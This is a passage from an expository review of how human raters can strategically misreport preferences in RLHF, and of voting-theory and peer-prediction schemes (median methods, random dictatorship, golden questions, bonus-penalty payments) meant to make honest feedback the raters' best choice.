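Amin and colleagues' lower bound is only an analogy, because it depends on a conflict of interest. The seller wants to know the buyer's value so that he can charge her more. A developer who trains an assistant for one person usually wants to know her values in order to serve them, so she gets the assistant she wants by answering honestly, provided the learner interprets her answers correctly. A closer parallel would be a paid rater who discovers that marking a reply as harmful opens a form with ten more questions. Like the buyer, she gains by hiding what she thinks, because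 she can avoid the extra work by calling harmful replies harmless.

Raters also tend to know less than these models assume. The buyer in the models knows the seller's full algorithm, but the contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots knew nothing about the learning method. The buyer's answers also set her own prices, whereas one rater among thousands may have little effect on the final system.

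The remedies are also less effective. If developers fix the pairs in advance, a rater can't influence which questions she is asked, but her answers still shape the trained policy. Fixing the pairs also has a drawback, since Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons collected entirely at the start captured only part of the goal. Delaying the use of answers has the same drawback, because raters don't see the behaviour the system has learned most recently.

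Penalizing raters is especially risky because honest people sometimes contradict themselves, as the PRISM scores showed. A system that treated every contradiction as a lie would punish many people who were only unsure.

Rewarding a rater with her own choice is also harder outside the laboratory. An economist can give a subject the lottery ticket she chose, or wait to see if it rains and then settle her bet. A developer could let a rater keep the assistant she prefers, but this is little reward if she is rating answers to other people's questions. Paying her according to how closely her answers match those of other raters raises separate difficulties.

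### Listeners who steer their recommendations

There is experimental evidence that ordinary people adjust their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built. They analysed 657 of them, excluding the rest for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what participants believed.

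The researchers varied two of the participants' beliefs about the program. They told about half of the participants that it would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the others only that it would learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest a description with no details.

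Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected recommendations used the buttons 3.6 more times than those who didn't. They also skipped songs within the first five seconds 3.0 more times, and listened to each song for roughly 18% less time. They seemed to be giving the program as much information as they could instead of enjoying the songs they liked.

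Cen and colleagues argue that the instructions' suggestions can't fully explain participants' behavior, because the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions didn't mention. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who often used music recommendation services (4.7 extra, compared with 1.5 among infrequent users), which makes sense if people who care more about recommendations try harder to influence them.

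However, if people were using the likes button to shape their recommendations, telling them that likes mattered should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, and the experiment showed no clear sign of this. Some participants may simply have followed the hint about likes, and those who expected recommendations may have been more interested in the task. The experiment shows that beliefs about the algorithm change behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many people were steering the algorithm or whether steering would have improved their recommendations.

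In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. One person had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds. About 47% of the answers described deliberate steering, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified them, and its results varied widely across ten separate sessions.

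### When steering helps the learner

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, argue that strategic answers can help a platform by giving it information it would otherwise miss. This can happen if the platform keeps its algorithm the same and its interests are close enough to the user's. Suppose a woman enjoys an occasional cat video, but the platform responds to any click on one by showing her only cat videos. If she skips them, she keeps the varied feed she prefers and the platform keeps a satisfied user, so both do better than if she clicked honestly.

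The harm comes when the platform uses her data for something else. Suppose it builds a better algorithm that could show her one cat video a day, and trains it on her old behaviour. That behaviour makes it look as if she dislikes cat videos, so the new algorithm never shows her any. Cen and her co-authors show that when users are strategic, a platform can perform worse with a wider range of models of its users, even though a wider range would normally improve its performance. The same could happen with comparisons between chatbot replies. A rater might favour very short replies because the current system is too wordy, and her answers would then mislead a developer who reused them to train a system that was already concise.

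Platforms may try to avoid this by tracking behaviour that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post, but this works only until users find out and change how they scroll. Cen and her co-authors also doubt that delaying the use of data would help much, because people think about how a platform will use their behaviour without caring much about when. In their model, users care only about the long-run result, so they are as patient as the buyer with γ = 1.

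They suggest removing the reason for steering instead. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them a minimum level of benefit. To move towards this, they propose letting people choose between several algorithms and giving them ways to provide feedback. For example, a listener who could ask directly for more punk would not need to click "like" on a song she hated.

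## Several raters competing to shape one system

When several people train one system, each person's answers affect what the others get. One rater can therefore gain at the others' expense, even if the developer wants to serve them all equally. By contrast, a listener who clicks "like" on a song she hates distorts only her own recommendations.

### How a false report changes the outcome

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two options. Each option has two features, and each rater has a weight for how much they value each feature. Say the features are detail and humour in a chatbot's replies. Option a has half a unit of each, while option b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. Nina cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and Omar cares only about humour, so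 his are (0, 1). The developer estimates their weights from comparisons and picks the option with the higher total value to the two of them.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Nina, honest weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Omar, honest weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Nina, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Apparent total if Nina lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, a wins, but if Nina pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, b wins. Her value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, Omar's drops to zero, and the real total falls from 1 to 3/4.

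The developer would struggle to notice this lie, because someone who actually disliked humour would give the same answers as Nina does when she lies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Nina picks b over a 56% of the time when she is honest and 68% when she lies.

Raters can still gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the option whose worst-off rater does best. Suppose Omar now values both features at 1/2. Option a is worth 1/2 to each rater and b is worth only 3/8 to Omar, so a wins if both are honest. If Nina again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to her. That makes her look like the worst-off rater under a, so b wins, which she prefers.

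A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine raters each value option a at 1 point and b at nothing, while a tenth values a at nothing and b at 0.01. Option b also comes with a coloured border that nobody cares about. If the method accepts claims of up to 10 points, the tenth rater can claim that the border is worth 10 to her. Option b then wins by 10 to 9, and the real total falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the loss can be almost the whole achievable value. The construction works only if the method lets one person claim as much as everyone else's real preferences add up to. A lower limit on claims would reduce the damage, but the method would then understate real preferences that exceed the limit.

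### Why honesty is expensive in general

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns rules that pick a winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

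Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by giving every option its own feature, so that raters' weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one rater's ranking or only ever choose between two options.

Obeying one rater can be very wasteful. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's favourite option is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other nine. The other nine share a favourite that is worth 1 to each of them and 0.99 to her. Obeying her yields a total value of about 1, while their favourite would yield 9.99. With k raters, the result can be k times worse than the best policy. A method limited to two options can do even worse, because both might be useless to everyone. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the bound holds even if the developer knows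 exactly what each rater reports.

Choosing the dictator by lottery is fairer but has the same worst case. Suppose ten friends each have a different favourite film, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the rest. Letting a randomly chosen friend pick the film always gives a total value of 1. A film that was everyone's second choice, worth 0.99 to each friend, would give 9.9.

These are worst cases. When raters mostly want the same thing, obeying one of them does little harm to the others. The theorem also assumes that raters could hold any ranking, so a developer who can rule out some rankings may be able to find a better strategyproof method.

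### Why medians resist exaggeration

One such restriction is that everyone has an ideal point on a scale and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. Suppose three people want a chatbot's replies to have 2, 3 and 9 paragraphs. The mean is 4.67, but the third person can raise it to 9 by claiming to want 22. The median is 3 either way. She could change it only by asking for fewer than 3 paragraphs, which would move it further from what she wants.

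A median resists exaggeration because it depends on which side of the middle each person is on, not on how far away they are. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect honest differences in how strongly people feel. If two people would each lose 1 point from a longer reply and a third would gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 2.67 points, but the median effect is a loss of 1.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

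Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in a training method that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates, the usual kind of Bradley–Terry fit). The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's answers, which gives her a weight for every feature.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence region containing all the weights that fit her answers reasonably well.
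3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantees depend on being able to set each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable outcomes form a box. For example, replies might be long or short and formal or casual in any combination. The system should then turn each feature fully up when its median weight is positive and fully down when it is negative. In effect, raters vote on whether they want more or less of each feature, so a rater who wants longer replies can't do better than vote for them.

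If the method could see every rater's weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. In practice it has to estimate them. Suppose a rater's true weight on humour is 0.1, but the plausible range runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The method might treat her as if she disliked humour, and she could avoid this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

gain from misreporting ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

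Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons per rater, δ the chance that the bound fails, and C a constant. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons leave some possible policies poorly covered. Other things being equal, quadrupling n halves the most the rater could gain.

A second bound limits how far the policy falls short of the highest average value:

loss ≤ C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

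The √(1/k) term is the error from using a median instead of a mean, and the √(1/n) term is the error from estimating the weights. κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in the ways the method still rewards, because doing so makes their real likes and dislikes clearer without reversing them.

Adding raters reduces the loss from using the median but increases the loss from estimation error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each of k raters has to make about k³ comparisons before the estimation loss is as small as the median loss, or 1,000 comparisons each for 10 raters and a million each for 100. These are upper limits, so the method may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a large group of raters who each answer a few dozen questions.

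The median term also depends on how preferences are distributed, as well as on the number of raters. The proof assumes that the median and mean always converge as more raters join, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically. But if two thirds of raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and one third have a weight of 10, the median stays at −1 and the mean at 2.67 however many people take part. The method would keep avoiding a feature whose total benefit to the group is greater than its total harm.

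### When the assumptions fail

If features can't vary independently, a rater can gain by lying even when the system uses the median of the reported weights. Suppose a third rater joins Nina and Omar, and the weights on detail and humour are now (1, 0.4) for Nina, (0.6, 1) for Omar and (0.7, 0) for the third rater. The medians are 0.7 for detail and 0.4 for humour, so a wins with a score of 0.55 against 0.525 for b. Nina prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.7. If she claims not to care about humour, its median falls to zero and b wins. The total value to the three raters, measured by their true weights, drops from 1.85 to 1.725. Nina gains because the only available option with more detail also has less humour, so understating her weight on humour can get her more detail.

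Real features often conflict in this way. For example, a reply can't be both very short and very thorough, so no policy can maximize both.

The method also assumes that the features are known in advance and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. It can't represent a rater who likes jokes in casual replies but hates them in formal ones unless the features include the combination of jokes and formality.

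The coverage requirement is also stricter than usual. To limit what a rater can gain by lying, each rater's comparisons must cover every policy the system could end up with, because a false report might push the system towards any of them. With honest data, covering the best policy is normally enough to find a good one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues published the final version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Its abstract lists these proofs and mentions no experiments. The method has the advantage of needing no payments, unlike schemes that pay raters to be honest. But it specifically addresses self-interested raters, and someone who enters false data to wreck a system may not care whether the result suits them.

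### Pooled answers as a Borda count

Most developers don't fit a model for each rater. They put everyone's answers together and fit one reward model, which hides who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information of this kind hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but that the reward model doesn't receive. They prove that the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as an old voting rule, the Borda count. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option:

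Borda count of A = average over the options B of P(A preferred to B).

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a score for each option that can take any value.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone answers consistently, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. The pooled fit puts B's score about 0.3 above A's. If the three replies start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 21 times as often as A, although most raters prefer A to either alternative.

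The majority can fix this by lying about C. If half of them claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 55% of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60%. The policy then produces A about four times as often as B. These raters don't want the system to produce C. They rank it above B only to hurt B, A's closest rival, a tactic voting theorists call burying.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, points out that raters who understand the rule can shape the outcome by choosing which comparisons to submit as well as how to label them. In the example, A's supporters could submit fewer comparisons between B and C, since B wins all of those when raters are honest.

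Pooling can also harm a minority when every rater is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its raters come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes a reply 0.1 points less valuable to the 80% of students who don't need it and 5 points more valuable to the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 0.92 points on average. But if every rater picks the reply that suits her own situation, 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the fitted score for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

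Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign that raters disagree or that they were judging by different standards. The researchers tested this approach on a dataset that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two. Developers still have to decide how to settle the disagreement, and raters still have a reason to exaggerate if the final choice depends on their reported scores.

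### Voting question by question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It considers a system that faces many separate questions, each with two answers. Raters vote on each question, and a rule turns their votes into a probability of choosing each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must always win.

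Any such rule is strategyproof if a rater's total value is the sum of her value on each question. Her vote on one question then doesn't affect her value on the others, so she does best by always voting for the answer she prefers. She can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't record how strongly she prefers an answer. The rule can use a simple majority or choose each answer with probability proportional to its votes.

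Choosing in proportion to votes is equivalent to a random dictatorship, where the system picks a rater by lottery and does what she would do. The developer must fix each rater's chance of selection before seeing any answers. If the lottery picks Nina, she wants the system to follow her real preference. If it picks someone else, her answers make no difference.

A developer doesn't need to build one model per rater and draw lots between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model by its impact, which they define as

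average over questions of [(features of the first answer − features of the second) × (chance of choosing the first − 1/2)].

The model's value to a rater is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. The baseline is a coin toss, which has zero impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's average impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. For the original choice between Nina and Omar, that model would pick a and b half the time each. Nina's false report of (1, −1) no longer helps, because her vote already goes to b.

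This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Voting question by question avoids dictatorship because each question has only two answers and raters value the questions separately. The box assumption behind the Pessimistic Median of MLEs similarly splits one large decision into a separate vote on each feature. Without such a split, the worst cases for strategyproof methods apply again.

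Voting by question is also hard to put into practice, because developers can't ask raters to vote on every question that users will put to a chatbot. They need a model of each rater to predict her votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that they already have each rater's reported weights, and leave out the errors in estimating them. Kleine Buening and colleagues study those errors and find that they can make it worthwhile for a rater to exaggerate.

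### When pooled RLHF rewards lying

Wojtowicz and colleagues also connect random dictatorship to ordinary RLHF. They prove that if a system receives the same mix of questions in use as in training, the pooled fit has the same impact as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the raters who supplied labels and copies her answer, including any randomness in it. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF is therefore a form of voting by question, which is strategyproof. If each rater's share of the labels is also the same on every question, it is a random dictatorship.

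Kleine Buening and colleagues find RLHF easy to manipulate because the raters in their model don't always choose the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a weak preference often picks the other answer, so she can gain influence by exaggerating her preference and choosing her preferred answer more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting a rater always benefits from exaggerating a little more, so no finite amount of exaggeration is best.

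With their original weights, Nina picks b 56% of the time and Omar picks it 38% of the time when both are honest, so the pooled model picks b 47% of the time. If Nina starts choosing b every time, the pooled figure rises to 69%. If Omar responds by always choosing a, it settles at 50%. Neither can exaggerate any further, and the result is the random dictatorship. Strategic raters can therefore turn pooled RLHF into a strategyproof rule by exaggerating as much as they can, but the developer then learns only which option each rater prefers and loses the information about strength of preference that made the average worth calculating.

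The more consistently a rater already answers, the less room she has to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the difference between pooled RLHF and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as honest raters become more consistent, though it shrinks more slowly when someone is nearly indifferent on a question. In a dataset about which patients should receive kidneys, people changed their answer on only 6.9% of repeated questions, so they had little room to exaggerate. The PRISM raters were less consistent and would have had more room.

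This result differs from the burying example, where every rater was perfectly decisive and lying still helped, because the two systems use the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues' system faces the same two-way choices that raters compared, and it picks each answer at the rate the reward model predicts. Some of those choices are between only B and C. A rater who falsely ranks C above B makes the system pick C more often in those cases, an outcome she likes less, and she gains nothing elsewhere to make up for it.

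A chatbot that always gives its highest-scoring reply never chooses between B and C when A is available. The lie then does the rater almost no harm and can put A on top. RLHF with a small β has much the same effect, because it turns modest score gaps into near-certain choices. The strategyproof result is therefore a poor guide to systems that developers have trained hard towards a single best reply, even if their raters are decisive.

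### What random dictatorship costs on real preferences

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, it would mention the grant only 20% of the time, although mentioning it every time has the highest average value. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the lottery weights, the fraction of the possible gain that a group of raters gets can be arbitrarily small. This typically happens when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

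To estimate the loss with real people, they used four existing sets of comparisons, in which people chose between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between groups of people or animals in trolley problems, and between chatbot replies. They estimated each person's weights from that person's own answers, then calculated how well a random dictatorship would do if everyone were equally likely to be selected. The table gives the loss as a share of the greatest possible gain over tossing a coin. It also gives the average size of the majority on a question and how often the weights predicted choices held back from fitting.

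| Choices between | Average majority | Gain lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Recipients of donated food | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Groups in trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, because a lottery sometimes follows the minority, and the minority is larger there. With only Nina and Omar, who always disagree, the lottery does no better than a coin toss and loses the whole possible gain. None of the four datasets comes close to this, but between a sixth and two fifths of the gain is still a lot to lose.

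Some of the figures are more reliable than others. The weights for trolley problems predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices in a sample of 200 people, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, so the 41.8% loss is based on preferences that the model captured badly. The food data come from just 19 people with 45 comparisons each, while the chatbot data cover 2,387 people. Adding squared terms to the weighted sums clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where a policy based on the sums without those terms lost about 1% of the possible value.

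All four figures also depend on comparing how strongly different people feel, which is uncertain for the same reason as in the example of Maya and Tom's offices. If the method counts careful answering as strong feeling, the "greatest possible gain" is partly an error, and the loss from ignoring strength of feeling is smaller than the table indicates. The loss could equally be larger if some people care deeply but answer carelessly.

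A developer deciding whether to accept this loss would also need to know how much harm lying would do in a pooled system. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what would happen if everyone reported honestly, and nobody in these datasets had an obvious reason to lie. If few raters would manipulate a pooled system, protecting it could do more harm than the manipulation itself. A majority vote on each question might also lose less than a lottery, since it is just as strategyproof and never follows the smaller side. However, it would always overrule a minority that feels strongly.

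Some people can also do badly even when the average is good. In the chatbot data, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and even the policy with the highest total value would each have left some people worse off than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by setting a minimum value for each person and giving more weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This lowers the average somewhat, mostly because of a few people whose preferences are hard to reconcile with everyone else's. It also relies on raters' reports of how strong their preferences are, which again gives them a reason to misreport.

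## Paying or weighting raters so that honesty is their best choice

A developer who pays raters can use the payment to make misreporting costly. Which payment works depends on why a rater would misreport.

A rater may answer dishonestly to save effort. If a company pays $0.80 per comparison, a rater who spends three minutes reading both replies earns $16 an hour, while one who clicks at random every ten seconds earns $288. A rater may also lie to earn more. If the company pays a bonus for agreement, for example, she may report what she expects most raters to say, so a bonus meant to make lazy raters read can give careful raters a new reason to lie. Or she may want to steer the system, like Nina, who pretended to dislike humour to get more detailed replies. A bonus of a few cents is unlikely to make Nina answer honestly.

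### Questions with known answers

A company can catch careless raters by mixing in golden questions, whose answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. In one version of the model, the rater reads carefully on a share θ of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest. If careful reading always gives the right answer to a golden question, her accuracy on them is (1 + θ)/2, or 90% when θ = 0.8. The company estimates θ from her answers and adds a bonus to her base wage if the estimate is high enough.

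A longer test measures θ more precisely, but a strategic rater can use that precision to put in less effort. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 20 golden questions, a rater who reads 80% of the questions carefully has a 96% chance of passing. With 100 golden questions, she has the same chance if she reads 71% carefully, and with 1,000 she needs to read only 64%. The company can raise the pass mark to keep her effort up, but she will again aim for an expected score just above it, so she can still lose the bonus through bad luck.

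Liu and colleagues prove that testing is much less efficient when the rater chooses her own effort. If her effort stayed fixed at a level safely above the pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. When she chooses her effort, and the company adjusts the contract to keep that effort at the level it wants, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best contract. Going from 10 to 100 golden questions cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. The variance matters because the raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept an uncertain bonus. If raters cared only about their average pay, one golden question would be enough.

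A good golden question looks like an ordinary question and has an answer that nearly all careful raters would give. Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to find candidates, picking the pairs on which the model is most certain, and suggest that experts check them before use. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of pairs. Careful raters can still disagree with the answer key. One who does so on one golden question in ten has only a 12% chance of matching it on all 20 questions of a test, so the pass mark has to allow some errors.

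A test with 90 people recruited through the website Prolific compared golden questions with a common survey check that tells people which option to select. Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on ordinary questions than raters who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than the gap between raters who passed the survey check and those who failed it. So golden questions can help identify careful raters, but the result doesn't show that they made anyone more careful, since the gap would also appear if each person's level of care never changed.

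Golden questions pay raters a bonus for matching an answer key, but they only cover comparisons on which careful raters nearly all agree. On other comparisons, a rater's bonus doesn't depend on whether she reports her values honestly, so someone who wants to tilt a chatbot's political views can still lie about politics.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model a rater who decides both how hard to work and whether to report what she thinks. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have. One concerns uninformed equilibria, in which raters answer without looking at what they are rating and none can gain by changing her behaviour alone. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can have all three properties.

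### Paying raters according to other raters' answers

When a company doesn't know the right answer, it can base a rater's pay on how her answers compare with other raters' answers, which is called peer prediction. The simplest scheme pays a rater whenever her answer matches someone else's. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for unverifiable answers and warns that paying for matches turns the task into guessing the majority. If 70% of raters prefer A, a rater who prefers B gets the bonus 30% of the time by being honest and 70% by claiming to prefer A. Raters who all click the left-hand option would also match every time, without reading anything.

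Later schemes try to pay raters only for agreement that comes from looking at the task. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking. The scheme can estimate the normal patterns of agreement it needs from reports on many tasks.

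Such schemes usually require the tasks to be interchangeable, which comparisons are not. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C too. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this link between comparisons into the basis of a payment. Suppose rater i compares item a with item a′. The program picks a third item, a″, and finds a rater j who compared a″ with a′ and a rater k who compared a″ with a. It records each answer s as 1 if the rater preferred the first item in her pair and −1 if she preferred the second. Rater i then receives

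bonus-penalty payment = s_i × s_j − s_i × s_k.

For example, Aiko compares tuna with squid and prefers tuna, so s_i = 1. Ben compares egg with squid and prefers egg, so s_j = 1. Chloe compares egg with tuna and prefers tuna, so s_k = −1. Aiko receives 1 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2. If she had claimed to prefer squid, she would have received −2. If Ben and Chloe had both chosen egg, her payment would have been zero whatever she said. The company can add 2 to every payment so that nobody owes money.

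Honest answers earn the most here if raters have broadly similar tastes but don't know in advance which items are popular. Aiko's preference for tuna is then evidence that tuna is good and squid isn't, so she should expect egg to beat squid more often than it beats tuna. For example, if the three items have scores of 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order and everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, her preference for tuna should lead her to expect egg to beat squid 58% of the time and tuna 42% of the time. On average, she earns 0.33 by answering honestly, earns nothing by tossing a coin, and loses 0.33 by reversing her answer.

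If every rater always picked the first item, everyone would earn zero, so the scheme doesn't reward agreement that ignores the items. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. One other strategy, in which everyone reverses every answer, pays the same. The company may also have to collect up to six times as many comparisons in total to complete the triples.

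### Where the bonus-penalty payment breaks down

The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a usually beats a′ and a′ usually beats a″, then a beats a″ more often than a beats a′ or a′ beats a″. The Bradley–Terry model has this property, but the earlier cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, doesn't. Suppose everyone knows about the cycle, and the program scores a rater who prefers A to B against two people chosen at random. C beats B a third of the time and A two thirds of the time, so an honest answer scores −2/3 on average and a false one scores 2/3.

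Even without a cycle, honesty may not be a rater's best choice if she knows that her tastes are unusual. Suppose Nora likes brief replies best, and knows that the other raters prefer detailed replies to medium ones and medium to brief. She compares a brief reply with a detailed one and honestly picks the brief one. Another rater picks the detailed reply over a medium one, and a third picks the medium reply over the brief one. Nora receives −2, but would have received 2 if she had picked the detailed reply. Chen and colleagues accept that their assumption of similar raters can fail when preferences are polarised, and give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest features while others want a cheap, stable phone.

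The payment therefore rewards Nora's answer only as evidence of what other people will say. This is reasonable if raters would mostly agree after a careful look, such as on which of two translations is more accurate, but it is a poor way to learn what Nora herself wants from a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues checked the scheme on an existing dataset in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what 249 of these people would have earned, averaging 100 payments for each person. Over 75% would have received a positive average payment if everyone was honest, compared with about half if everyone answered at random. Someone who answered at random while the others were honest would usually have earned less than if they had been honest too.

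The test conditions somewhat favoured the scheme. All 249 people were women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same part of Japan. The researchers selected them to limit violations of transitivity, though the scheme also worked when they relaxed the selection. Up to a quarter of honest raters would have earned nothing or less. Some were probably unlucky, but others may have had unusual tastes and would have done better by answering at random. The researchers compared honesty only with random answers, so the test doesn't show how much a rater with unusual tastes could have gained by reporting the popular ranking.

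A second test used listening records from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm to evaluate a version of the scheme that replaces transitivity with friendship. Each person says whether she listens to an artist, earns a bonus if a friend gives the same answer, and is penalised if someone who isn't a friend does. For Lady Gaga, honest users would have earned 0.37 on average, while users answering at random would have earned almost nothing. This supports the idea of rewarding one kind of agreement and penalising another, but it provides little evidence about comparisons.

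### Rankings and raters who dislike risk

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for simple agreement, but use rankings instead of single answers. Each rater ranks several items, and the program pays her for every pair that she and a randomly drawn peer put in the same order. If she doesn't know beforehand which items others will favour, her own ranking is her best guess at her peer's, so she has no reason to guess the majority. The proof allows some raters to be more careful than others, but they must all be judging the same underlying order. Nora would still do better by hiding her preference.

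The ranking scheme also helps with raters who dislike risk. Most peer-prediction schemes make honesty best only on average. A rater who needs $50 by Friday might prefer a dishonest strategy that pays less on average but is more likely to reach $50. Under the ranking scheme, honesty gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount as lying does. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no existing scheme offered this guarantee without strong assumptions. A company can add the guarantee to an existing scheme by turning each score into a lottery ticket for a fixed prize, but the payment then often becomes less sensitive to the quality of a rater's answers. In tests on simulated data and the sushi rankings, the ranking scheme was the most sensitive of the schemes compared.

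### How people respond to these payments

Proofs about equilibria don't show which equilibrium people will choose. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with an online game about Halloween. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same unknown house and then told a clown which sweet she had. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type of house and 70% at the other, so a player's own sweet was evidence of what the others had. In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and the clown paid each player based on her claim and that of one other player, chosen at random.

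| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects to earn about $0.92 by telling the truth and $0.67 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays $0.91 per round on average. But if everyone claims to have M&M's every time, everyone gets $1.50. The players couldn't talk to one another, yet many groups learned this from the record of past claims. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% ended with everyone honest.

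Making it less profitable to give identical answers did not make people honest. In a four-player version, honesty paid $0.50 on average and identical answers paid only $0.15. Fewer than 2% of games settled on everyone claiming M&M's, but none settled on honesty. When players earned a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds told the truth throughout.

The experiment is a serious warning about peer prediction, though Lehmann notes that its design favoured flat pay. Players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. A rater paid a flat fee to read two long replies is much more tempted to guess. The players also met the same partners repeatedly, which made coordination easier, and a company can prevent this by matching strangers. The bonus-penalty payment would give players nothing for identical claims, but the four-player version shows that this may not be enough.

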